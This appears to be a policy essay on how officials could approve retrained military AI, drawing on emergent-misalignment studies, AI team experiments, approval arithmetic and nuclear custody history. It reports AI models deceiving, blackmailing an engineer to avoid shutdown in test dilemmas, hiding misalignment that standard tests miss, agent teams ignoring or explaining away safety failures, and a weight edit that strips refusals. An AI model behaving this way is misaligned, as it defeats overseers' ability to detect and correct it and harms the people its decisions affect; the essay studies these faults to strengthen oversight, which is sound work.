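Most studies of emergent misalignment report one number, the share of answers that a grader considers misaligned. Domingues and colleagues tested how much that number leaves out. They retrained eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, which gave 104 retrained models. Using 3,202 test items, they measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and giving dangerous instructions, before and after retraining. They excluded items on the same subject as the training, because a model trained on bad medical advice will obviously give more of it.

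For each behaviour, they calculated how far the model had moved towards the worst possible result:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model deceives in 20% of test items before retraining and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. A shift of zero means no change, and a negative shift means an improvement.

The usual single score tracked the overall size of the change well but often did not show which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of retrained models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the standard eight-question test, even though discrimination shifted by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced a score of zero, although deception shifted by 0.31.

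Refusal rates were an even poorer guide. Each model's average refusal rate changed by less than seven percentage points, while the average shift in bad behaviour reached 0.565 in the worst case. An approver who monitored only refusal rates would have missed most of that shift.

The same data also changed some models much more than others. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the training method reached only part of the Qwen model's unusual structure. A defence ministry that switched to a different base model could not reuse its old test results, even if it retrained the new model on the same examples.

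Some of the apparent misbehaviour may be lost competence. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, and a less able model gives more wrong answers even if its disposition hasn't changed. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained matched copies on the same questions with good answers, to separate the effect of the bad answers from the effect of retraining in general. Those copies showed almost no shift. The study is limited because language models graded the answers and the researchers trained each combination only once.

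### Faults that ordinary tests miss

In practice, bad examples usually make up a small part of a larger, mostly sound dataset. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied such mixtures by retraining GPT-4o on the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the training examples. With this instruction, 22.3% of answers were misaligned even when insecure code made up only 20% of the data.

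In a second experiment, one model learned from a set of recipes in which 20%, all for fish dishes, contained a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The model also did as well as the original model on a general test of truthfulness.

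Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment in their tests by training on just 200 good examples. However, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples. The extra training often made the models look safe on standard tests, but they could still misbehave when a question resembled the original training.

A similar fault in the drones could easily escape notice. Suppose the people who labelled the training scenes made careless mistakes in footage of dust storms, and the retrained drones misjudge 22% of such scenes. If ten scenes in a general test of 1,000 show dust storms, the fault adds about two errors to the total. Testers would find it only if they examined dust storms separately, and they would have a reason to do so only if they knew how the training data had been collected.

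### Training to the test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a clear example of retraining that improves a test result more than it improves the model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with fictional dilemmas in which a model can achieve its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of these tests.

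The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always behaved properly. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they then used answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving properly, the rate fell to about 3%. Both datasets showed the right conduct, so an approver checking the examples for bad behaviour would have found both acceptable.

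Training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Similarly, the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

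A different dataset, in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked better. It matched the improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the resulting model also did better in a wider audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

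Retraining can achieve a stated aim. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude retrained models without human direction to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as violating privacy. It improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. However, Kutasov and colleagues also improved scores on their target test by training on near copies of it, so an approver would still need results from tests that had no part in the retraining.

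In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is an expert's judgement about one company's models, given without figures. Together with the work on emergent misalignment, it suggests that narrow training may affect behaviour far beyond its purpose, while training meant to have a broad effect may not spread far enough.

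### Looking inside the model

Engineers may eventually be able to supplement tests by examining a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues compared this activity before and after retraining and found a pattern associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The pattern sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary tests did.

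Testers may also be able to anticipate which situations will cause trouble, and test those most thoroughly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before retraining could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

These methods are better suited to warning of a problem early than to certifying that a model is safe. Wang and colleagues developed theirs on models they had deliberately made misaligned, and a model that lacks one known warning sign may have another problem. Still, internal checks are becoming more important as newer models, Lindsey reports, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. An approver should not treat a model's explanation of a decision as a full account of how the model reached it.

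### Refusals in military language models

The closest published evidence to the drone case comes from EdgeRunner AI, a US company that builds language models for the military. Its *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) introduced a model that runs on local devices without a network connection and presented it as equal to GPT-5 on military tasks. Tests of how often the model refused to answer were still in preparation. When FitzGerald and colleagues ran such tests in 2026, it refused 96.7% of 221 questions written by US Army veterans, a rate that could not have been predicted from its high scores on military knowledge.

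The company then altered the model's weights to reduce refusals. This technique served the same purpose as ordinary retraining, though it worked differently, and could likewise have side effects. The model answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%. Its scores on ten tests of military tasks fell by an average of 2% relative to the original, while its score on a test of truthfulness fell by 13%.

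Stronger versions of the change reduced performance on military tasks more. One answered 93% of the questions but scored 14% lower on those tasks. The losses also varied between tests. A version that answered about 80% of the questions scored 5% lower on average, but 16% lower on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft and no lower on one of the tests for combat medics. The researchers examined tasks that heavily altered models had started to get wrong and found no major pattern, only more frequent mistakes in reasoning. An approver who saw only the average would not know that aircrew, for instance, were getting a much worse assistant.

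FitzGerald and colleagues want to remove only the refusals that obstruct military missions and keep other safety behaviour, but their results show that this is hard. A nearly unaltered version of the model refused 95% of a set of harmful requests unrelated to military work, while the version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused 57% of them. The military question sets contain only legitimate queries, so they don't test whether the model would still refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

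The refusal rate also depends heavily on who chooses the questions. The veterans picked questions they expected models to refuse, and GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of them. The same model averaged 94.3% accuracy on *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, so it must have refused few of those questions. The highest refusal rate listed for any model on that benchmark was 1.7%, but refusals tended to occur on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may engage or how to handle detainees. A file that reported only a 2% refusal rate would leave out how the testers chose the questions and which ones the model refused.

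### What the Pentagon's testers can establish

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, and the complex way a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Frequent updates make testing harder still. As a result, testers and executives are less able to generalise from particular tests when they decide whether to buy or field a system.

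The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing testable requirements, and testing training datasets as well as finished models. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property. For the drones, engineers might be able to prove that software outside the model blocks any missile launch when the reported target position is within 500 metres of a village on the stored map. They could not prove in the same way that the model recognises farm trucks, because nobody has a complete mathematical definition of how a farm truck looks to a camera.

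The first edition leaves fuller coverage of generative AI, including language models, to later releases. In 2025, an official approving a retrained targeting assistant of this kind would therefore have had less guidance on testing it than one approving a new image classifier.

### What the approvers can judge about the drones

No civilian official, lawyer, commander or engineer could work out how the drones will behave by looking through the new training scenes. But they can all judge the purpose of the change, whether the tests cover the situations that matter, and how many mistakes are acceptable.

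To make that last judgement, they need to see how the old and new models handle the same scenes. The fall from 30% to 10% does not reveal how many outcomes change, but a paired test does. In 1,000 ambiguous scenes, it might produce these results:

| | New model holds fire | New model fires |
|---|---|---|
| Old model held fire | 80 scenes | 220 scenes |
| Old model fired | 20 scenes | 680 scenes |

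Here 240 outcomes change, with 220 trucks newly attacked and 20 newly spared. Each scene contains one truck, and the testers know whether it was civilian or military. If 44 of the newly attacked trucks and 12 of the newly spared ones are civilian, the new fleet attacks 32 more civilian trucks and 168 more military ones than the old fleet did. A minister can decide whether that trade-off is acceptable without knowing anything about neural networks.

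With 220 new strikes in the sample, the true share of civilian trucks among such strikes could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 25%. This range assumes that the test scenes resemble the places where the drones will fly, which is for commanders and intelligence officers to assess.

Detecting rare but grave errors requires much larger tests. The drones would have to pass 3,000 varied scenes of surrender without a mistake, rather than 300, before testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate in such scenes was below about 0.1%.

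Checking many behaviours also produces false alarms. If testers compare 40 behaviours and flag any difference that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, they should expect about two flags even if nothing has changed. The approvers should therefore agree before the test on how large a change in each behaviour would matter. Otherwise, a programme office could dismiss a real problem as noise, or an opponent of the change could cite a chance result as grounds for rejecting it.

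### What the approval file should contain

All three approvers should receive the same core evidence, so that none of them approves a different version of the facts. For the drone fleet, the file should include:

- **The aim and its limits.** The file should state the intended change in measurable terms and list the behaviour that must stay the same, such as holding fire on ambulances, obeying an order to abort and staying inside geographic boundaries.
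- **The exact versions.** A second training run on the same data can produce a different model, so approval should apply to one specific set of weights. The file should identify both those weights and the approved version that serves as the baseline.
- **The origin of the training data.** Approvers cannot predict behaviour from this record, but testers can use it to design scenes that resemble the training data, including any part with doubtful labels. Investigators will need it if the drones later fail.
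- **Before-and-after results on the intended change.** These should be paired, as in the table above, with separate figures for each type of terrain, weather and target.
- **Before-and-after results on everything else that matters.** People outside the training team should choose these tests and keep them from the engineers until the model is finished. The results should appear behaviour by behaviour, because an average could hide a serious decline.
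- **A comparison model, for major changes.** Engineers would retrain a second copy in the same way, on the same scenes, but with labels that keep the old level of caution. If both copies get worse at recognising ambulances, the retraining process is probably responsible, and if only one does, the new labels probably are.
- **Known gaps.** The file should list conditions that nobody tested, results that the testers could not explain, and the signs that should lead commanders to restore the old version.

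Preparing such a file would take far longer than adding a new mine to an underwater drone's detection model. Updates like this would need only a short version, with the recognition results and a standard set of checks on other behaviour. If those checks found an unexpected change, the update would need the full file.

Each approver would also need a few pages on the questions in their own area. The civilian official's pages should express the test results as expected consequences in the war. If the fleet meets 500 ambiguous scenes a month, 32 extra civilian trucks per 1,000 scenes means about 16 a month. The pages should also give a range around that figure and the estimated consequences of leaving the fleet as it is, because otherwise refusing the change would look free of risk.

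The lawyer's pages should cover the intended firing rule and the tests of how the system treats people the law protects. They should list each failure in those tests individually, because a lawyer can learn more from one strike on a surrendering soldier than from a small change in a percentage.

The commander needs to know where and when the drones' behaviour will differ. It would be useful to run the new model on drones in flight while the old one stays in control, and record each time the new one would have acted differently. After two weeks, the commander would have a list of real places and times to compare with what troops on the ground saw. Because the new model would not control the drones, the exercise could not show how the enemy or nearby civilians would respond to a more aggressive fleet.

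## Whether several approvers catch more errors than one

A complete approval file protects people only if those who sign it notice what is wrong. Three approvers should miss fewer faults than one if they judge independently and each reads as carefully as they would alone. Evidence from bribery experiments, hospitals and teams of AI agents suggests that both conditions are often unmet.

### The arithmetic of approval

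Let *d* be the probability that an approver blocks a harmful change, and *f* the probability that the same approver wrongly blocks a sound one. If all *n* approvers must agree and each judges independently, the probabilities multiply:

- share of harmful changes that pass = (1 − d)ⁿ
- share of sound changes that pass = (1 − f)ⁿ

Nobody has measured these probabilities for officials who review retrained models, so the values here are illustrative. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, a single approver lets through 40% of harmful changes and blocks 10% of sound ones. Three approvers let through 6.4% of harmful changes (0.4³) but block 27.1% of sound ones (1 − 0.9³).

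The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used a model of this kind to compare ways of organising decisions. They also considered committees that can act without unanimity. With the same illustrative approvers, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful changes that pass | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 40% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 35.2% | 2.8% |
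| All three must approve | 6.4% | 27.1% |

Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should demand more agreement when more of the proposals are bad, or when a bad one does more damage. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed retrainings are harmful. Requiring all three approvers to agree, instead of two, stops about 2.9 more harmful changes but also blocks about 21.9 more sound ones. Unanimity is better only if a harmful change does more than 7.6 times as much damage as losing a sound one. A ministry might well judge the damage to be that much greater for a change that lowers the firing threshold on armed drones, but probably not for one that teaches an underwater drone to recognise a new mine. If half of all proposals were harmful, unanimity would be better even if a harmful change did slightly less damage than losing a sound one.

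Approvers can review a proposal at the same time or one after another. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, each level sees only the proposals that the level below approved. The pass rates are the same as for a unanimous committee, but a hierarchy needs fewer reviews because nobody reviews a proposal that someone has already rejected. In the drone example, with 10% of proposals harmful, the average falls only from 3 reviews per proposal to 2.6, since most proposals are sound and reach the top level. If each review takes two weeks, an approved change takes six weeks in a hierarchy, compared with two when everyone reviews it at once.

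### Shared blind spots

The 6.4% figure depends heavily on the approvers making errors independently. Suppose the training labels treat soldiers who are trying to surrender as ordinary enemy troops, and only the lawyer knows why that matters. The official and the commander will approve the change, so 40% of such changes pass, the same as if the lawyer were the only approver. The other two reviews still cause delay and block some sound changes. Under a two-of-three rule the result would be far worse, because the official and the commander could outvote the lawyer every time. This is a further reason to give the lawyer a veto on legality and not to expect the other approvers to make up for a poor legal review.

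Approvers can also share a blind spot because they all read the same file. Suppose a quarter of harmful changes have faults that do not appear in the file, such as a weakness in dust storms that nobody tested, and each approver catches 80% of the rest. Each approver still catches 60% of harmful changes overall, but three together let through 25.6%, four times the figure for independent approvers. Nearly all of these are changes whose faults are missing from the file, so ten more approvers could not push the figure below 25%. A second team of testers that used its own scenes and took no part in the training might bring it lower.

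### When each approver checks less

Sharing the task could also lower *d*, the share of harmful changes each approver catches. If *d* fell from 60% to 25%, three approvers together would pass 42.2% of harmful changes (0.75³), while a single approver who still caught 60% would pass 40%. Joint approval would let through more harmful changes than that single approver only if *d* fell below about 26%, a drop of more than half.

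Joint approvers have some reason to check less carefully than a sole approver, who lets a harmful change through by missing it. If two approvers each independently catch 60% of harmful changes, a third approver's care makes a difference only in the 16% of cases that both miss. An overworked commander might reasonably spend the afternoon on something else, and the official and the lawyer might reason the same way.

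Some leniency is harmless. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models reviewers who see an imperfect estimate of a project's value and approve it if the estimate exceeds a chosen cut-off. The best cut-off was lower for reviewers whose decisions a second reviewer would recheck than for firms that could each approve a project alone. A lower cut-off lets more bad projects through but also blocks fewer good ones. In the drone example, it might reduce *d* to 0.35 and *f* to 0.03. Three such approvers would let through 27.5% of harmful changes and block 8.7% of sound ones, and both rates are lower than the single approver's. The harm comes when people read less of the file, because they then catch fewer faults without becoming any better at recognising sound changes.

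Scott Sagan, a political scientist, made a similar argument about nuclear guards. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could increase the risks it was supposed to reduce, for three reasons. One fault can disable several guards at once, for example if a guard is secretly working with the attackers. Guards may shirk because others are on duty. And an organisation that feels well protected may take greater risks. Engineers might likewise propose bolder retraining because three people will check it.

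Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, examined the numbers. As Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains, Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with a guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard for each one added. At six guards, the whole force is useless. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition would multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. Applying the approval formula to these assumptions gives quite different results:

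| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's harsh assumption, three guards do better than one, though two would do slightly better than three. Bunn's main objection is that there is no public data on how fast effectiveness declines as more guards are added. Larger numbers can also help, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away while a larger force may stand its ground, and a site with more staff can require two people to be present for critical tasks. Similarly, a lawyer who doubts a retraining plan might speak up more readily if a second approver could share the criticism.

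*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared faults. A simulation can show that such a mechanism works in principle, but how strong the mechanism is depends on the simulation's assumptions.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers not to assume that trusted staff will stay loyal. Unlike a disloyal guard, who can open a gate for attackers, a disloyal approver cannot push a harmful retraining through alone, because the others must also agree. However, a disloyal approver can block a sound retraining. The people best placed to corrupt the whole process are those who prepare the file for the approvers.

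### Two officials and a bribe

Many organisations require two people to approve sensitive transactions, a practice known as the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it as a safeguard against corruption, with 192 participants at the University of Munich. One player, acting as a firm, could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the offer, accept it and do the firm a favour, or accept it and do nothing. The favour gave the firm 16 units but cost the official 4 and outsiders 24. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the loss was taken from a donation to a medical charity. The same partners played ten rounds for real money.

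In half the treatments, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and after that the honest choice prevailed, so either official could veto corruption.

A single official completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If two officials had decided independently at the single official's rate, about 6% of deals would have gone through. Schikora's analysis of the messages suggests that talk of profit displaced concern for the people who would lose. The pairs also became better at maintaining a profitable long-term relationship with the firm, rewarding large bribes more reliably than single officials did.

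The experiment gives reason to worry about approvers who share an interest and can persuade one another. If an official, a lawyer and a commander all expect praise for a more aggressive fleet, their discussion could weaken doubts that each would have acted on alone. But the officials in Munich acted knowingly and earned money from it. Approvers who overlook a fault in a file are making an honest mistake, and a colleague has no reason to talk them out of correcting it.

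*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the people who offer bribes, rather than those who take them, and found different results. The principle made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Because the results are mixed, a ministry cannot assume that a second signature prevents or encourages collusion.

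### Double-checking in hospitals

Double-checks in hospitals are a closer comparison, because the two nurses involved usually both want to catch the error. Before giving a drug, they verify the patient and the drug. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes a study in which observers watched teams treat simulated child emergencies. The teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that the double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but missed the mistake.

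Staff also skip much of the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, staff spotted or avoided a median of six of eight hazards but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose. A 2026 review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, lists reasons nurses do not follow the procedure, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one, in which the second nurse mostly confirms what the first has already said, but a completed form does not show which kind took place.

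It remains uncertain whether double-checking reduces errors overall. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking works better than a single check. Most of the comparative studies in that review had not established whether the nurses checked independently, so the weak results may reflect poor checking. The intensive-care study itself found omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions and associated double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omission.

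Surveys point in both directions:

- Anaesthetists at eight Ethiopian teaching hospitals who did not always double-check their drugs had about 3.5 times the risk of medication errors, according to *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*. People who skip checks may be less careful in other ways too.
- *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, compared units that double-checked every drug during preparation with units that double-checked only the most dangerous ones. The selective units had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year. But units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that checked everything, and some units may have introduced selective checks because they already had many errors.

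The Italian result is evidence against reserving joint approval for the riskiest retraining, but it is too weak to rule it out. The distinction between independent and primed checks is more useful. If the commander's office tells the lawyer and the official in a summary that the tests look sound, they will read the file expecting to agree. Each approver should therefore write down a provisional judgement before seeing anyone else's.

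### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to check less, or feel less answerable, because others share the task. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané wrote about it in 1968 in their work on bystanders in emergencies. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude models in their paper *Aligning AI Teams*.

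In one task, the models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They aimed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both for the patients in the test. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

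Teams usually struck a more dangerous balance than the single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases they caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Programmers tended to work only on their own parts, so often nobody ran the complete program on real patient records. When agents noticed missed cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

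The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, a programmer could not finish a part until a reviewer had approved it. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other's work, and reviews by the manager, and in some runs they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these closed the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

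Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the five models compared with the ordinary team, about as much as using a single agent did. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. Srinivasan and colleagues could statistically explain about three quarters of the lead's effect by whether any agent had tested the complete program, found harm and tried to fix it. They observed those behaviours without assigning them, so this part of the analysis does not prove cause and effect.

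The second task was a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. A safety lead alone improved the safety score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, so naming a lead evidently does not guarantee an improvement. A lead and a written specification together improved the score by 8.5 points, still short of the single agent's 12.4-point advantage.

These agents were building software, and the safety lead could repair a fault, whereas an approver can only refuse a change. The agents all ran on Claude models, and human officials may behave differently. The failure of reviewer approval is still relevant to joint approval because each reviewer could pass a part while the whole remained unsafe. For the drones, the lawyer might approve the firing rule, the commander confirm the military need, and the official accept the expected number of mistakes, without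 anyone noticing that the engineers had tested an earlier set of weights. One named person should be responsible for checking the whole package and have the power to send it back.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose all three approve the drone retraining, the fleet then destroys an ambulance, and each approver blames someone else. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

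Thompson considered two common ways of assigning responsibility. One holds the most senior official responsible for everything, even though that person may have had no control over the fault. The other blames the organisation as a whole, which lets off individuals who could have prevented the harm. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion gave them a good excuse.

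Joint approval helps with part of this problem. Any approver could have stopped the change, so none can claim, as an outvoted committee member can, that refusing would have been useless. But one approver among several can still easily feel unimportant. Sah and Stiglitz observe that more important decisions usually need more people's approval, which makes each person's role matter less. They suggest that this may help explain why even people in apparently powerful positions feel powerless.

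Separate written findings are the usual reply to Thompson's problem. Instead of signing one shared form, each approver answers a set question, states what evidence they examined and signs alone, much as several US officials write their own assessments of the nuclear stockpile. After the strike on the ambulance, investigators could compare each finding with the file:

- If the tests included no ambulances and the lawyer certified that they covered everyone the law protects, the lawyer is answerable.
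- If the tests included ambulances, and the engineers left the failures out of the file, the engineers are answerable and the approvers have a good excuse.
- If the file predicted about 16 extra strikes on civilian vehicles a month and the official accepted that number, the official must defend the policy, even though the model worked as expected.

Written findings that divide the questions among approvers make it clear who should have caught a fault, but they also leave only one person looking for it. If only the lawyer examines the treatment of protected people, 40% of changes with that kind of fault pass, rather than 6.4%. For the gravest faults, a second lawyer working separately would help more than a signature from another office. Two lawyers who each catch 60% would let through 16%, but they would also block 19% of sound changes. The other approvers should also be free to report faults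 outside their own question, though the duty to look for those faults should stay with the approver assigned to them.

Findings can also turn into routine paperwork, as hospital double-check forms can. Even a single named decision-maker may face no punishment, as the Kabul strike showed, so the threat of an inquiry may not be enough to make people read carefully.

A ministry could measure how carefully approvers read. Nuclear sites in the United States stage mock attacks to test their guards, and Bunn proposed using the results to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He noted that guards know when a test is under way, which makes it less realistic. The ministry could avoid this problem by planting known faults in retraining files without warning, then withdrawing the files before any change took effect. Some approvers would believe they were the only reader, and others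 would know that two colleagues had the same file. If a lawyer caught 24 of 40 planted faults, the true rate would probably lie between about 45% and 74%. Comparing the two groups would show whether sharing the task had made people less careful, and whether their catch rate had fallen close to 26%, the level at which three approvers together catch no more than one working alone.

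## Shared civilian and military authority over nuclear weapons

The yearly assessment of the US nuclear stockpile is a precedent for separate written findings, since four officials each report their own judgement to the President. Two older arrangements relied on physical control. From 1946 a civilian commission held the bombs that the US armed forces would have to use, and under a 1958 agreement British and American officers each held a key to the Thor missiles in Britain. All three are less similar to retraining than the Pentagon's senior review is, but they show how divided authority works when there is pressure to act quickly.

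### The dispute over custody

The US Army ran the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the work to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five full-time civilians, after Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on its board. According to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the commission developed, made and kept the weapons, though the President could transfer any of these functions to the armed forces. Officers could advise the commission through a liaison committee.

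*Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control of nuclear weapons, traces "assertive" control to this Act. Because officers did not have the bomb, civilians did not have to rely on them to obey an order against using it. Supporters of the Act also expected scientists to cooperate more readily with a civilian body.

The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs for practical reasons. They needed immediate access in an emergency, their planners needed to know each bomb's exact location and condition, and their crews needed experience handling and repairing the weapons they would use. General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the armed forces' atomic weapons organisation, warned in a memorandum he drafted in 1948 against giving one function "two masters". He argued that even diligent people could fail to act if they were unsure who was supposed to do what.

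Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. Scientists who inspected them also learned how to improve them. Donald Carpenter, the civilian chairman of the liaison committee, suggested a compromise in which the military would take the bombs and the scientists would keep access for research, but David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, refused.

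In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and President Harry Truman sent bombers to Europe while their atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Three days later Truman said publicly that custody belonged with the civil authorities. In a formal reply he cited public policy, the close link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world.

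Bradbury's objection soon lost its force. By 1950 one storage site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. The commission still had legal custody, but it had too few staff to do this work alone and relied on the people it was supposed to check. A defence ministry would be in much the same position if it had the right to approve retrained models but the unit that wanted them did all the testing.

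### How custody moved to the military

Early nuclear bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion until crews inserted a capsule of nuclear material. Presidents could therefore let the military hold the rest of the weapon while the Atomic Energy Commission kept the capsule.

| Year | What the armed forces received |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts, for training and for storage overseas and on aircraft carriers |
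| 1951 | A small number of nuclear parts, which went to Guam |
| 1953 | More nuclear parts, to match non-nuclear parts already at sea and at bases where the United States alone could decide to put them |
| 1955 | Approval for weapons of up to 600 kilotons at bases and at sea, while the commission kept custody of larger ones stored there |
| 1959 | All weapons at operational bases and on ships, about 82% of the stockpile |
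| 1967 | The remaining finished weapons |

The limit of 600 kilotons was about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. To enforce it, the commission posted civilian custodians at military bases. Nobody could insert a capsule in one of the larger weapons unless a custodian approved and was present.

Commanders complained that this left them unable to prepare for an attack. Crews had to install the capsule before they loaded the bomb. If a base evacuated its aircraft before the President authorised a transfer, the aircraft would leave with incomplete weapons and have to land again before they could strike. A practice alert in June 1955 also revealed delays in authorising transfers and notifying the custodians.

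In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of the Atomic Energy Commission's finished weapons to the armed forces whenever certain senior commanders declared a defence emergency. The commission also began appointing military officers as its custodians, first on ships and then at every operational location with the larger weapons. A base commander could therefore represent both the armed forces and the civilian body meant to check them. The commission formally kept custody, but the check had become very weak. A joint-approval rule for retraining military AI could fail in the same way if busy approvers delegated their signatures to officers in the unit that had asked for the change.

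The US nuclear stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in April 1947 to more than 12,000 by mid-1959. Missiles also cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes. By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission held only about 6% of the stockpile, at eight sites that the military already ran, and its chairman proposed transferring the rest to the military. This would eliminate 36 posts and save $293,000 a year.

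### What replaced physical custody

The President's control over the use of nuclear weapons became the main civilian check. Under principles that Truman approved in September 1952, the armed forces could hold the weapons but could use them only if the President authorised the Secretary of Defense to do so. However, in 1956 Eisenhower gave advance authority to use them in the air defence of the United States, and the Secretaries of Defense and State approved the rules of engagement.

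Presidents also decided how many weapons the military could send to bases and ships. By 1967 they approved an annual plan with limits for each region and type of weapon, after the Defense Department had obtained agreement from the State Department and the commission. The Secretary of Defense could exceed the regional and type limits by 10% in an unforeseen emergency. The military thus managed individual weapons within limits that civilian leaders had set in advance.

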